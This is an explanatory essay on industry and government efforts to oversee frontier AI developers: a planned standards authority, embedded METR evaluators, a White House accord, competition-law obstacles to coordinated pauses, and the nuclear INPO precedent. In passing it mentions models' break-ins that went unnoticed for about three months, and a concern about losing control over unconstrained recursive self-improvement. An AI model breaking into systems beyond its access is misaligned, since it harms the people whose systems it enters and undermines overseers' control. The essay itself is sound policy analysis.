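Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They were discussing one before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government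 oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted to work with the government. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards first. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself. They were considering METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, which could create a conflict of interest if the body also accredited METR.

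*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are basing the new authority on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government commission supervises it. Without such a law, a developer that disliked the new authority's findings could leave and keep selling its models.

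### Pacing and the embedded evaluators

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as controlling when developers in a given country, or everywhere, build AI above a specified level of ability. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter asking for the tools to do this. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and several co-founders signed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

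In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of development together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic committed only to the first step because it was the only one the company could take alone.

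Anthropic has partly kept its commitment. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge the redactions without revealing what they cover.

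The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has begun reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. This partly makes up for the lack of an outside review, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. thezvi concludes that neither company is giving the full access it promised. That seems right, although METR's right to dispute redactions in public is a real protection, because a company that hid something important would risk embarrassment.

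In November, Amodei went further and proposed a law requiring risk assessments, audits, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Two weeks is enough to run many tests, but the company took about three months to notice its models' break-ins, so it could easily miss a similar problem in that time. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

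### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September includes Meta and Nvidia, which are missing from the standards plan and have the most reason to resist one. The trade-off for its wide membership is that it requires less of its signatories. They agreed on 3 December to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

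These dates are useful because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor has enough access, or whether one company's minimum standards resemble another's. A company that misses a date faces no legal penalty, though the government is a large customer and could show its displeasure in other ways.

### Competition law

Competitors who agree to slow down together are also agreeing to limit what they sell, which competition law often forbids. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and concern for safety isn't necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

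*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from GovAI, describes how an agreement between AI developers could work. When a model fails a set of safety tests, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the dangerous ability the tests revealed, put precautions in place, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing* treats competition law as one of the main obstacles.

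The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Warning others about a flaw doesn't restrict anyone's output, and American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Common standards are riskier if the largest companies write them in a way that excludes smaller ones. A promise not to build models above a certain ability is the riskiest because it limits the product itself. Pachocki and other OpenAI leaders want limits of this kind, though *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

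Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Congress could also exempt narrow safety agreements from competition law, or a regulator could set the limits itself so that companies wouldn't need an agreement. Huijts suggests that carefully structured talks on common standards may already be lawful in Europe. Competition law is therefore a good reason to involve governments in a joint slowdown, but it doesn't justify keeping incidents secret or stop any company from pausing alone.

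### Meta, open-weight developers and China

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the accord, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects common safety standards. He argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors without limits, as Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports.

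The planned standards authority would probably exclude Meta and most open-weight developers until their models became capable enough. They would then have to meet standards their competitors had written.

Companies that want to cooperate still attack one another in public. In late November, Business Standard reported that Altman and Wang had criticised Anthropic for being too willing to hand decisions to AI. Amodei called the charge absurd and dismissed some of his rivals' messaging as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Such a dispute can push each company to prove it is the more careful one, but it also makes companies less able to disclose their mistakes to one another.

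Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down. Amodei thinks that stopping altogether would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But Mathur says Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The argument is therefore much weaker against a short pause than against a year-long one. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might begin with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international agreement.

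The American and Chinese governments have barely started to cooperate. The White House took steps in September towards an incident hotline with China, which would help each country learn of an accident quickly but wouldn't limit what either one builds. Amodei wants to combine such cooperation with tighter controls on chips. Those controls make cooperation harder, because China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back. But the United States might offer to ease them in exchange for limits it could verify. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked all member states on 23 November to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, which would at least give China a part in writing the rules.

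### The nuclear industry's example

Competitors have policed one another before. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. INPO sends experienced staff, some from other operators, to inspect each plant, and then grades it. It also collects reports of mishaps and circulates the lessons. The grades are confidential, but other operators' executives hear about them, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

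The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the operators accepted this because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each operator therefore had a strong interest in how well the others ran their plants.

AI companies have less of this shared interest. When the US government suspended Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, its competitors could apparently keep selling theirs. A disaster that killed many people might well bring restrictions on every AI company, but a smaller failure at one company can send its customers to the others.

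Nuclear operators also had little to lose by admitting inspectors from another company, because most sold electricity in separate areas. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn things that could help OpenAI win customers. Evaluators from METR avoid most of that problem, so they are a better choice for AI than inspectors from competitors. INPO's inspectors also had a fairly good idea of what a well-run plant looked like, but nobody yet has a similarly good idea of how to train a model that is safe to leave unsupervised.

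The greatest difference is that INPO had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the owner's top executives left after INPO pressed its criticisms again. If a developer ignored the planned standards authority for as long, the authority could publish its criticisms or expel the company, but nobody would have comparable power to shut the developer down.
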